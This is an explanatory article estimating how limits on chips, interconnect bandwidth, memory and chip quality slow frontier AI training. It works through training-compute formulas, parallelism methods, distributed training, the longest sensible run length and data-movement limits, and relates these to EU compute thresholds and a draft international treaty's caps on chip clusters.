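# Estimating how much limits on hardware slow the training of frontier AI models

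## Why training needs many chips with fast links between them

Frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, are trained on thousands of specialised chips, usually in one place and with very fast links between them. A developer with fewer chips in one place, slower links, less memory or weaker chips can often still train the same model, but needs more time, computation or money. This increase is the efficiency penalty of the hardware limit. Companies need to estimate it when they decide whether to spread a training run over several data centres, as do governments when they judge what an export control or a cap on the size of computing clusters would achieve.

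### One training step

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. The adjustable numbers in the formula are its parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Newer models have long surpassed it, but it is a convenient example because Meta published the details of its training run in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

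Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide from the AI company Hugging Face, divides a training step into three parts. In the forward pass, the chips run text through the model to get its predictions. In the backward pass, they compute the gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Then an optimiser uses the gradient to adjust every parameter a little.

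A batch is the text that goes into one training step. Recent runs typically use 4 to 60 million tokens per batch, and Llama 3.1 405B used 16 million in the configurations Meta reports. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but beyond the critical batch size, adding more data to each step saves few further steps. This limits how many chips can usefully share the work of one step.

### Training compute

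The standard measure of the size of a training run is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into it. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, a good approximation is

C = 6 × N × D

The derivation in How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook from researchers at Google DeepMind, is short. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass needs two calculations of that same size, one for the gradient of the parameters and one to carry the signal back to earlier layers, which makes 4 more. Meta trained its 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, so

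C = 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is also the figure that Meta gives.

The formula leaves out part of the computation in the attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones. By the textbook's rule, the missing share is roughly the length of the text window divided by eight times the model's internal width. For Llama 3.1 405B, this is about 6% at the window of about 8,000 tokens that Meta used for most of the training. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, N should count only the active parameters per token, as in the compute table of *ÜberWeb* (2026).

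Training compute also equals the number of chips, times the speed each one achieves, times the duration of the run, a formula given in a guide to training costs by the research group EleutherAI. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s, an NVIDIA chip that has become a common unit of computing power. Each achieved about 400 trillion operations per second, or 41% of its peak, a percentage called the utilisation. At this speed, one H100 would need about 3,000 years to complete the run, and 16,384 would need at least 67 days.

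A single chip also has too little memory. With the usual optimiser, training needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameters, their gradients and the optimiser's state. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* gives a total of 6,480 GB for a model with 405 billion parameters. An H100 has 80 GB, so this data would fill 81 of them, leaving no room for the intermediate results of the forward pass.

### How large a model, on how much data

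Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many small training runs, that predict the loss of a larger one. The best known comes from the 2022 "Chinchilla" study, in which Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can get below, the second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow. For a fixed amount of training compute, more parameters mean fewer tokens, so the loss is lowest at some intermediate model size. Hoffmann and colleagues found that this optimum is at about 20 tokens per parameter at every scale, so a hundred times more compute calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the data.

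The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from one set of experiments, and other data give other ratios. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the Chinchilla study's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the ratio stayed near 20 whichever count they used. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports 10 to 12. Meta's own experiments pointed to 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens, a ratio of 41. In *Skaling* (2026), the ratio falls as compute grows, and extrapolations depend heavily on the choice of formula. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the Chinchilla formula fitted to that dataset gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while the rival fits give 20 to 40. An estimate for a frontier-scale run should therefore treat the ratio as an uncertain input. Meta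 also observed that the loss changes less and less around the optimum as compute grows, so missing the best ratio by a modest amount raises the loss only slightly.

Developers also depart from the optimum on purpose. A smaller model is cheaper to run after training, which can justify overtraining it (training it on far more data than is optimal for its size). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts Llama 3 8B at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

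### Why chips exchange gradients at every step

Data parallelism is the simplest way to use many chips for one training run. Each chip, or group of chips, holds a full copy of the model (a replica) and works on its own share of the batch. The main phase of Meta's run used 128 replicas, each spread over 128 chips.

All replicas of the model begin a step with identical parameters. Each computes a gradient from its own share of the text, and the average of these gradients is the gradient of the whole batch. The replicas all use this average to make the same update, so they remain identical. If they skip the exchange, each replica's parameters change to fit its own data, and averaging the parameters later doesn't give the same result as averaging the gradients at every step. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, note that simply exchanging less often degrades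 the model severely, a problem that low-communication methods such as DiLoCo try to avoid.

In an example from Kryś and colleagues, each training step takes 4 seconds of computing and 1 second of exchange, so the chips spend 20% of the run waiting. If the exchange took 60 seconds, as it might over the public internet, the chips would compute for only 6.25% of the time.

A well-built system hides much of the time spent exchanging gradients by overlapping it with computation. The backward pass finishes the model's last layers first, so chips can exchange those gradients while still working on the earlier layers. They wait only if the exchange takes longer than the computation it overlaps with. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* expresses this as a requirement that the number of tokens per chip in each batch exceed the chip's arithmetic speed divided by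 the speed of its links. For Google's TPU v5p chip, the threshold is about 850 tokens when all its links carry gradients, so a batch of 16 million tokens can keep about 18,800 chips busy.

The condition implies that a faster chip needs faster links, or its extra speed is wasted. It also implies that adding chips without increasing the batch size leaves each chip with less arithmetic to do during the exchange, so chips are more likely to end up waiting for it. Meta saw a mild form of this effect when it went from 8,192 to 16,384 chips with the same batch size and utilisation fell from 43% to 41%.

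### Bandwidth and latency

The time an exchange takes depends on the link's bandwidth and latency. Bandwidth is the amount of data the link carries per second. Latency is the delay before even the smallest message arrives. Doubling the bandwidth halves the time a large transfer needs but does not reduce latency.

Bandwidths vary by a factor of tens of thousands. In the table below, the figures for servers, community hardware and distant data centres come from *Beyond A Single AI Cluster*, a survey by Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025). The household figure comes from *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The last column shows the calculated time to send one full set of 32-bit gradients for a model with 405 billion parameters over a single link.

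| Link | Bandwidth | Time to send the gradients once |
|---|---|---|
| Between chips in one server | over 4,000 Gbit/s | about 3 seconds |
| Between servers in Meta's cluster | 400 Gbit/s | 32 seconds |
| Community hardware, at best | 10 Gbit/s | 22 minutes |
| Between distant data centres, ordinary connection | hundreds of Mbit/s | 4 to 36 hours |
| Household upload | about 60 Mbit/s | 2.5 days |

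Inside a data centre, the actual wait is much shorter than the table suggests because the chips send in parallel. Each of the 128 chips in one of Meta's replicas has its own 400 Gbit/s link and sends only its own part of the gradients. This takes about a quarter of a second, while a whole step takes about six seconds. A household can't spread the transfer over many links in this way. Epoch AI considers how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, by plain data parallelism over home connections. Each exchange would take about 8 days, and the run would need some 235,000 exchanges, for a total of around 5,000 years.

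The row for distant data centres shows the bandwidth of ordinary connections, not the most that fibre can carry. A company that leases cables or lays its own can have far more.

Spending more cannot remove the delay that distance causes. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, explains in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that every connection along a route adds a fixed delay, and that light in fibre travels at two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A signal therefore needs about 25 milliseconds to travel 5,000 km, compared with tens of microseconds to cross Meta's cluster. The longer delay hardly matters for one exchange of gradients every six seconds.

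Delay between chips matters a lot for other ways of dividing the work. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each layer of the model. They must swap intermediate results before and after each block of calculations, and the next calculation cannot start until the swap is complete. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and each needs at least four swaps, counting the forward and backward passes, which makes about 500 delays in a row. If the chips were 5,000 km apart, travel time alone would add more than 12 seconds for every portion of text. Meta kept tensor parallelism inside single servers of eight chips.

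### Four kinds of limit

Below, "site" means a group of chips with fast links between them and slower links to other groups. Hardware can constrain a training run in four ways.

- **Chips per site.** A site with 1,000 H100s, at the speed Meta achieved, would need three years for Llama 3.1 405B. The developer must wait, train a lesser model or join several sites together.
- **Bandwidth between sites.** Once a run spans several sites, slow links between them leave chips idle or force the replicas to merge less often.
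- **Memory per site.** If each site holds its own replica, its memory caps the size of the model. Eight H100s have 640 GB, enough for at most 40 billion parameters at 16 bytes each.
- **Chip quality.** Chips differ in arithmetic speed, in the size and speed of their memory and in the speed of their links. Mixed chips bring a further difficulty, since the slowest can hold up the rest.

A cap on chips per site slows training only a little if the links between sites have high bandwidth, but a great deal if they don't.

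### Distributed and decentralised training

Terms for training across several sites vary. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one central entity coordinates physically distant pools of chips, from decentralised training, in which a community contributes the chips and no central entity coordinates them. They give xAI's Grok 3 as an example of ordinary centralised training, by one party at one location, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of distributed training. Their example of decentralised training is INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that the startup Prime Intellect trained on contributed machines in several countries, although by their account no training protocol was yet fully decentralised in 2025.

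Other writers use different terms. Epoch AI calls both kinds of training "decentralized", while Dong and colleagues distinguish "organizational" from "community-driven" decentralisation. The algorithms are largely the same, but a company with its own fibre and identical chips faces a very different penalty from a network of volunteers, so it is worth checking which kind a source means before using its numbers.

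### Who meets these limits

Large AI companies run short of electrical power in any one location, which limits how many chips they can use at each site. They face hardly any of the other limits on hardware. Epoch AI forecasts that the largest training runs will need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, and few places can supply that much. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI judges that a 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites, joined by 4,800 km of fibre, is technically feasible.

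Volunteer networks can meet all four at once. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pretraining runs on these networks used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used in frontier runs. The largest active network it found had an effective speed of 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, roughly what 2,250 of Meta's H100s achieved.

Countries under export controls have trouble buying the best chips, so their developers train on weaker ones or on fewer. These developers may still have access to well-equipped sites with good links. Kryś and colleagues expect such controls to remain effective even as low-communication methods improve, because these methods change how developers can use chips but don't change the number they need. They also suggest that controls should cover the links inside a server and memory speed, as well as arithmetic.

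The hypothetical case is developers under a possible international agreement on AI. The parties would set the limits, such as a maximum number of chips at any site without inspectors. A cap like this is meant to slow developers, but it would do so only to the extent that training across many small sites is less efficient than training at one large site.

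## Stating the question: the limit, the baseline and the unit of the penalty

The question of how much a hardware limit slows training has no answer until the person making the estimate specifies exactly what the limit covers, which run without the limit serves as the baseline, and whether the two runs are matched on the quality of the finished model, calendar time or budget.

### The limit

"At most 16 chips per site" is too vague to calculate with. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller version. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. The treaty would require monitoring of any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100-equivalents or more memory than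 16 H100s (1,280 GB). One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Chips belong to one group if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers total more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they work on a task together.

Each of these clauses can change an estimate. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, another MIRI paper, models training across many small sites and applies only the limit on computing capacity. A site with fifty older A100 chips stays within that limit and has 4,000 GB of memory, enough for a model with 250 billion parameters at 16 bytes each. Sixteen H100s can hold at most 80 billion. The A100 site would therefore have about three times the memory that the draft treaty's memory clause allows. The treaty also counts chips that work on a task together as one group, so a run across many such sites would break it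 however small each site was. Rahman's results therefore show what small sites can physically do, not what the treaty permits.

The number format also matters, because an H100 performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones but counts as one H100-equivalent either way. Scher and colleagues write that 16 H100s would take around a week to perform 10²² FLOP. That is correct if the chips run at about half of their 8-bit peak, but at 40% of the 16-bit peak they would take 18 days. The calculations below use 40% of the 16-bit peak except where another format is given.

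### The baseline

The baseline is centralised training with no limit on the size of the site, but this doesn't specify how many chips the site has. One of Rahman's examples has 34 sites with 16 GH200s each. The GH200 is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. If the baseline is the same 544 chips in one place, the penalty is the loss from splitting them up, which is a factor of 2.7. If the baseline is a site with 100,000 H100s, the developer also has 184 times fewer chips, and the penalty is a factor of about 500. The smaller factor is the right one for judging training methods, while the larger is more relevant to how a cap affects a developer who could otherwise have built the large site.

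The largest site also keeps growing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the doubling time of the leading machines' performance at nine months. A June 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* has the record for a single data centre doubling every seven months since August 2024. At that pace the record would grow elevenfold during a two-year run, so a comparison with "the largest cluster" needs a date.

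### Four penalties and how to convert them

Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,384 H100s over at least 67 days. Suppose a limit forces the developer to split the same chips over several sites. The replicas learn less from each operation, so the run needs 1.5 times as much training compute to reach the same quality. This factor is the compute multiplier, m. The chips also spend more time waiting, so utilisation falls by a quarter, from U₀ = 41% to U = 31%. The multiplier and the fall in utilisation are invented to show how the four penalties relate.

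| Penalty | Held constant | Size of the penalty | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra calendar time | Quality, chips | m × U₀/U | 134 days instead of 67 |
| Extra training compute | Quality | m | 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Extra hardware cost | Quality, calendar time | m × U₀/U × ratio of prices per chip | 32,768 chips instead of 16,384 |
| Lower quality | Training compute | 1/m | A model worth 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of centralised training |

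Chips add to the time and expense of a run while they wait, but they perform no operations, so the compute multiplier does not include this waiting. The omission matters greatly when the links are slow. In Rahman's largest example, 4,706 sites with 16 H100s each perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations to match a centralised run of 10²⁶, a compute multiplier of 2.5. The hardware costs $3.8 billion. A single site running at 40% utilisation would need about 2,000 H100s to finish in the same time, about two years, and would cost around $100 million at the same prices. The cost penalty is nearly 40 because the chips in the split run work at less than 3% of their 8-bit peak.

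A developer who doubles the number of sites to finish on schedule also has more replicas to merge, which can raise the compute multiplier, m. In Rahman's model, going from 7 to 34 sites takes almost five times the hardware but yields only three times the centralised-equivalent compute. The table's rule for converting extra time into extra hardware therefore gives a lower bound on the hardware needed, unless the estimator recalculates m for the larger number of sites.

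Quality is the hardest of the four to express. With the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in the Chinchilla study (0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data), the part of the loss that training can remove is roughly proportional to compute to the power of −0.15. Making compute 1.5 times less effective therefore raises this part of the loss by about 6%, which most readers would find hard to interpret. It is clearer to give the centralised training compute that would produce an equally good model, or to convert the gap into a delay. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading models grows by a factor of about 4.2 a year, so a factor of 1.5 equals three to four months of growth.

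### Operations performed, centralised-equivalent compute and quality

Three different numbers can all pass for "the compute" of a constrained run. Rahman's 34 sites show how far apart they can be.

- **Operations performed** are what the chips actually do for the training, here 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- **Centralised-equivalent compute** is what one large site would spend to bring a model of the same size to the same quality. Here 63% of the work is lost through splitting the run, which leaves 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
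- **Quality-adjusted compute** also corrects for a badly proportioned model. Each site's memory holds only 160 billion parameters, so the developer trains this model on seven times the optimal amount of data. A centralised run with the best model size would reach the same quality with 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The gap widens as runs grow. Rahman writes that 625 small sites reach the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which is true of centralised-equivalent compute. The sites perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations to reach it, but the quality-adjusted figure is 1.2 × 10²⁵, less than a third of what Meta used. The match in centralised-equivalent compute therefore does not mean that the resulting model would be as good as Llama.

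Legal thresholds are generally set in operations performed. The EU's AI Act places additional duties on developers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out how to count operations. Developers can calculate the total from their chips and running time or from 6 × parameters × tokens. They count every operation equally, whatever the number format, and their estimate should be accurate to within 30%. If they average several sets of model weights, the compute used to train those weights also counts, which would seem to cover the replicas of a distributed run.

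Neither method discounts compute for inefficiency. By this count, the 34 sites use 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far over the EU threshold, while a well-proportioned centralised model of the same quality would stay under it. About 13 of the sites would be enough to cross the threshold. Rahman gives the number needed as 34, but that calculation uses centralised-equivalent compute, so it overstates how much hardware it would take for the law to apply.

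The legal count also differs from a plain count of pretraining operations. The European Commission includes the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples that the developer discards. It excludes evaluations, failed experiments and the recalculation of intermediate results to save memory.

Quality-adjusted compute is the best of the three guides to what a model can do, though Rahman considers it too pessimistic about modestly overtrained models. If the centralised developer would also have overtrained a small model to save on running costs, part of the correction isn't a penalty of the hardware limit. The correction is also only as certain as the assumed best ratio of data to parameters.

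### One site and no partners

The simplest constrained run takes place on a single site that may not grow. There are no replicas at other sites to merge and no slow links, so the compute multiplier is 1 as long as the model fits into memory. The whole penalty is then calendar time:

time = training compute / (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

For H100s at 40% utilisation, this gives:

| H100s | Operations in 740 days | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
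|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 × 10²³ | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 29 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 3 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 7 hours | 5 months |

The run in the last column takes 13 times as much compute as training Llama 3.1 405B did. A developer with 100,000 chips can finish it on an ordinary schedule, but one with 10,000 would need four years, and with 16 chips the run is infeasible. Even a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which Scher and colleagues would ban training, would take 16 H100s five years. Using 8-bit numbers throughout would at best halve that time.

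Neither memory nor reliability is a serious obstacle in the 16-chip case. At 20 tokens per parameter, the best use of 4 × 10²³ FLOP is a model with about 58 billion parameters, which needs about 920 GB of the 1,280 GB available. Rahman calculates from Meta's records that an H100 cluster has one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, so 16 chips would have about six failures in 740 days.

Nobody would want the result of a 40-year training run, so the table needs a limit on how long a developer would sensibly train. The 740 days come from a formula for that limit.

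### The longest sensible training run

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) considers a developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed deadline and has to decide when to start training. Starting early leaves more time for training, but waiting gives the developer better chips for the money, better training methods and a larger budget.

Suppose that these advantages together grow at a rate of g per year, and that the developer keeps the chips and methods of the first day until the end. A run of T years then has T years of computing, but everything it uses is worse by a factor of e^(−gT) than what will be available at the deadline. What the developer gets is proportional to

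T × e^(−gT)

The derivative of this is (1 − gT) × e^(−gT), which is zero when T = 1/g. Any longer run would lose to one that started later. Splitting g into hardware, software and investment gives

T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three rates are natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors. Rahman uses 1.37 for the computing speed a dollar buys, 3 for the efficiency of training methods and 3.5 for spending on frontier runs. The logarithms are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, which add up to 2.67, so T is 0.375 years or 4.5 months. (Putting in the percentages themselves, 37%, 200% and 250%, is an easy mistake and gives 2.5 months.)

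Rahman assumes that under the draft treaty, annual growth would be 6% in hardware, 50% in software and 3% in spending. The logarithms now add up to only 0.49, and T rises to 740 days.

Slower progress outside thus makes a slow run more worthwhile. Today, if a developer spent two years training a model at a small site, competitors with newer chips and methods would overtake it long before it was finished. If the treaty holds everyone else back, the same model may still be worth having after two years. A run of 740 days is 5.4 times as long as one of 4.5 months, so a site can perform 5.4 times as many operations in it. On these assumptions, a cap that cut the number of chips at a site by a factor of five would only roughly offset the longer run.

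### How well the assumption holds up

Software accounts for over four fifths of the 0.49, so the 740 days depend mostly on how well a treaty would suppress research. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress in training methods with legal restrictions on research. Rahman's 50% a year comes from correspondence with them and assumes that the restrictions only partly succeed. It isn't a measurement, and other values give quite different results:

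| Software progress per year | Longest sensible run | Operations of 16 H100s in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.7 years | 7 × 10²³ |
| 50% | 2 years | 4 × 10²³ |
| 100% | 1.3 years | 2.6 × 10²³ |
| 200%, as today | 10 months | 1.7 × 10²³ |

The formula also fits a single capped site less well than it fits a developer who can keep adding sites. If the cap is a fixed number of H100-equivalents, faster chips don't make the site any faster, because fewer of them are allowed, and a larger budget doesn't help either. Only better methods are worth waiting for, so T is 1/g_S, or about 900 days if methods improve by 50% a year. That would bring the 16-chip total to 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is not a large change.

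Even without a cap, it is unclear how to account for spending. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a developer whose budget grows can buy more chips during the run instead of delaying the start. In an analysis they added in May 2026, allowing for this raises their limit from 6.5 to 10.2 months. In a separate update, Epoch AI leaves out spending and gets 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. On that version, the treaty would roughly triple the longest sensible run, to just under 790 days. The choice of how to treat spending affects the estimate for today's world but barely changes the estimate under a treaty, because spending hardly grows there anyway.

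Most of the other factors that the model leaves out favor shorter runs. Uncertain progress discourages developers from tying up money in one long project, and long runs are more likely to hit bugs that force a restart. Sevilla and colleagues also warn that the model does not apply to developers who rent a small share of the available chips, because they can wait until shortly before the deadline and then use many chips for a short time.

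Actual training runs are shorter than the formula allows but getting longer. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* notes that they rarely exceed six months. In a dataset of 38 leading language models since 2020, Epoch AI found that training time grew by about 1.4 times a year. At that rate, it would reach the limit of roughly nine months around 2027. These findings are compatible with the formula as an upper bound, but they don't show that developers follow its reasoning when they choose the length of their runs. Developers may instead be weighing further improvement against the disadvantages of a late release. No frontier run has come near two years, so only the argument supports the 740-day figure.

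An estimate should therefore include a shorter run as well. In six months, the 34 sites would perform about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, with a centralised-equivalent compute of 2.5 × 10²⁴. Both figures are below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so Rahman's argument that the configurations in the paper would exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins even in six months can't be true of the 34 sites. To reach the same centralised-equivalent compute in six months as in 740 days, the developer would need more than four times as many sites.

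## Modelling the baseline: what a single large cluster can achieve

An unconstrained run also wastes much of its hardware's capacity. Meta's chips reached 41% of their peak speed while training Llama 3.1 405B, and the run stopped unexpectedly several times a day. Suppose that chips spread over many small sites would reach 20% of their peak. They would run at a fifth of the speed of a perfect cluster, but at about half the speed of Meta's. Estimating the penalty therefore requires a realistic figure for the large cluster, which has to be modelled for clusters bigger than any that exist.

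*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models how large a training run can become before its chips spend too much of their time moving data. It reduces a language model to a stack of layers, each with two large matrices (grids of parameters) that multiply the tokens passing through. This covers most of the arithmetic in a real model but, like the formula 6 × N × D, leaves out part of the attention mechanism. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several pairs of matrices, and every token goes through one pair. Each pair is called an expert.

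### Four ways to divide the work

Chips can share this work in four ways, and large runs combine several of them.

| Method | What the chips divide | What they exchange | Total traffic per step grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch | Gradients, once per step | Parameters × replicas |
| Tensor parallelism | Each matrix | Partial results, after each multiplication | Tokens × layers × width × √chips |
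| Pipeline parallelism | The stack of layers | Results, at each boundary between stages | Tokens × width × stages |
| Expert parallelism | The experts | Results, at nearly every layer | Tokens × width × layers |

In data parallelism, each replica must receive about two numbers per parameter per step. Suppose 128 replicas each have their own gradient for one parameter, all need the total, and each message carries one partial sum. No replica can have the total before the 127th message, and the other 127 replicas must then each receive at least one more message. That makes at least 254 messages, or just under two per replica. For Meta's run, receiving two numbers per parameter instead of one doubles the time for an exchange from a quarter of a second to about half a second.

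Pipeline parallelism needs little traffic but leaves chips idle at the start and end of each step, when the first tokens have not yet reached the last stage or the last tokens have already left the first. Developers shorten this wait by cutting the batch into small portions, called microbatches, that follow each other through the pipeline. With p stages and m microbatches, the idle share of the time is

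(p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

With 16 stages and 16 microbatches, the idle share is 48%. If each stage handles eight separate groups of layers instead of one, the effective number of microbatches rises eightfold and the idle share falls to 10%. Meta used 16 stages, with 16 text windows per replica on 16,384 chips and 32 on 8,192. If each window was one microbatch and each stage had eight groups of layers, the idle share would be 10.5% on the larger cluster and 5.5% on the smaller one. That difference would be enough to explain why utilisation fell from 43% on the smaller cluster to 41% on the larger.

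Expert parallelism is harder to scale than its modest traffic suggests. NVIDIA explains that chips must exchange data at every layer, so small delays add up until the chips can no longer overlap them with computation, and adding more chips no longer helps.

Combining the methods requires less communication between chips than relying on one, because the number of chips is the product of the degrees of parallelism, while the traffic grows more like their sum. Epoch AI gives the example of Falcon-180B, which was trained on 4,096 chips as 64 replicas, each with 8 pipeline stages of 8 chips.

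### How large a batch can usefully be

Data and pipeline parallelism both cut up the batch, so a larger batch lets more chips take part. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a standard approximation for what one training step achieves with a batch of B tokens:

reduction in loss = largest possible reduction / (1 + critical batch size / B)

At the critical batch size, a training step makes half as much progress as it would with an infinitely large batch. Doubling the batch size raises this to two thirds, so each step uses twice the data but makes only a third more progress.

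The critical batch size grows during training and with the scale of the run, because a better model's remaining errors are subtler and take more text to correct. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume it grows with the sixth root of training compute, so a run with 1,000 times more compute can use a batch only about three times larger. At 20 tokens per parameter, that run trains on 32 times more text, so it must complete ten times as many steps in the same period.

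Later evidence points to faster growth in the critical batch size. *Power Lines* (2025) cites a law that Zhang and colleagues fitted in 2024, which puts the critical batch size at 22.91 × D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens. Epoch AI quotes the same law with a coefficient of 17.75. For Llama's 15.6 trillion training tokens, the two versions give critical batch sizes of 36 million and 28 million tokens, above the 16 million that Meta used. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) describes it as a standard finding that the critical batch size grows with the square root of the number of training tokens. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also finds that the number of steps needed at a given batch size depends on the amount of data and hardly on the size of the model. These laws imply that the critical batch size grows with roughly the fourth root of compute. But the 2024 law comes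 from a model with 302 million parameters, so applying it to frontier models is a long extrapolation.

### The limit from bandwidth

A server stays busy only if each piece of its work contains enough arithmetic for the data it has to fetch. A server with eight H100s can perform S = 7.9 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second and receive 2 × 10¹¹ numbers per second from other servers. Suppose it holds a square tile of d × d parameters from each of the two matrices in a layer. For every b tokens, the forward and backward passes take 12 × d² × b operations, and the server must receive 8 × d × b numbers. These take equally long when

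d = 2/3 × arithmetic speed / link speed ≈ 26,400

With smaller tiles, the server has to wait for its links to transfer data. Memory speed sets a similar minimum of 591 tokens for b, because the server has to read and rewrite its accumulated gradients for each group of tokens.

Tiles of this size spread a model with N parameters over N/(2d²) servers. If every layer is its own pipeline stage, each replica needs about 2L groups of b tokens to keep L layers busy, so a batch of B tokens can feed B/(2Lb) replicas. The product is the largest number of servers that can work efficiently:

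servers = B × N / (4 × L × d² × b)

A larger model can occupy more servers, but its training compute grows faster, as 120 × N² at 20 tokens per parameter. The largest model that these servers can finish in a time t therefore has

N = B × S × t / (480 × L × d² × b)

parameters. With a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and three months (7.9 million seconds), N is about 13 trillion. The training compute is 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and the run occupies some 307,000 servers, or 2.5 million H100s. Any larger run must use smaller tiles or take longer.

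The result is accurate only to within an order of magnitude or two. The limit on training compute depends on the square of B/L and the fourth power of d, so a twofold error in d changes it sixteenfold. The limit also assumes 20 tokens per parameter, and training on twice as much data per parameter with the same batch size halves it.

### The limit from latency

More chips can make up for poor utilisation, but they cannot shorten a sequence of steps that have to follow each other. Each training step passes through all the layers twice, forward and backward, with two multiplications per layer each way. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured that an A100 needs at least 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest multiplication. They allow 9 microseconds in all, to include communication between chips. With 100 layers, a training step then takes at least

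4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

Meta's steps took about six seconds, so current runs are far above this floor. At 3.6 milliseconds per step, a three-month run can take at most 2.2 billion steps. With 4 million tokens per step, that is enough to train a model with 440 trillion parameters, using about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Adding more chips would not make a larger run possible in that time. The fastest pipeline schedule uses chips inefficiently, so a run that keeps its chips well used is limited to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, a ninth as much.

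Money would probably run out first. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

### What moves the limits

Their full model replaces these formulas with a simulation. It covers the levels of memory inside a chip and the faster and slower links between chips, and it searches for the quickest way to divide each run. The limit is the point where utilisation drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. For three-month runs of models without separate experts, it gives:

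| Assumptions | Training compute at which utilisation falls below the limit |
|---|---|
| A100 servers | 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| H100 servers (the baseline) | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| H100s, all delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| H100s, links as fast as those in a server between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| H100s, both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| H100s, batch size grows as D^0.47 | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
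| H100s, batch size grows as compute^0.33 | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

The H100's limit is lower than the older A100's because its links and memory have improved less than its arithmetic speed. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the limit with specialised fast links at about 10³⁰ FLOP, between the simulated figure and the 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP from the latency formula.

Epoch AI published the D^0.47 row alongside the original results because the new batch-size law had appeared only days before. Given the later findings on batch size, its figure now looks like a better central estimate than 2 × 10²⁸. The last row uses a law from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider it rather optimistic.

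Wider models with fewer layers would also help. Halving the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same would quadruple the limit, if the model learned just as well. Nobody knows how much this would reduce the model's quality. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph inferred their rule for the number of layers from the models in the Chinchilla study, which did not test whether those shapes were the best.

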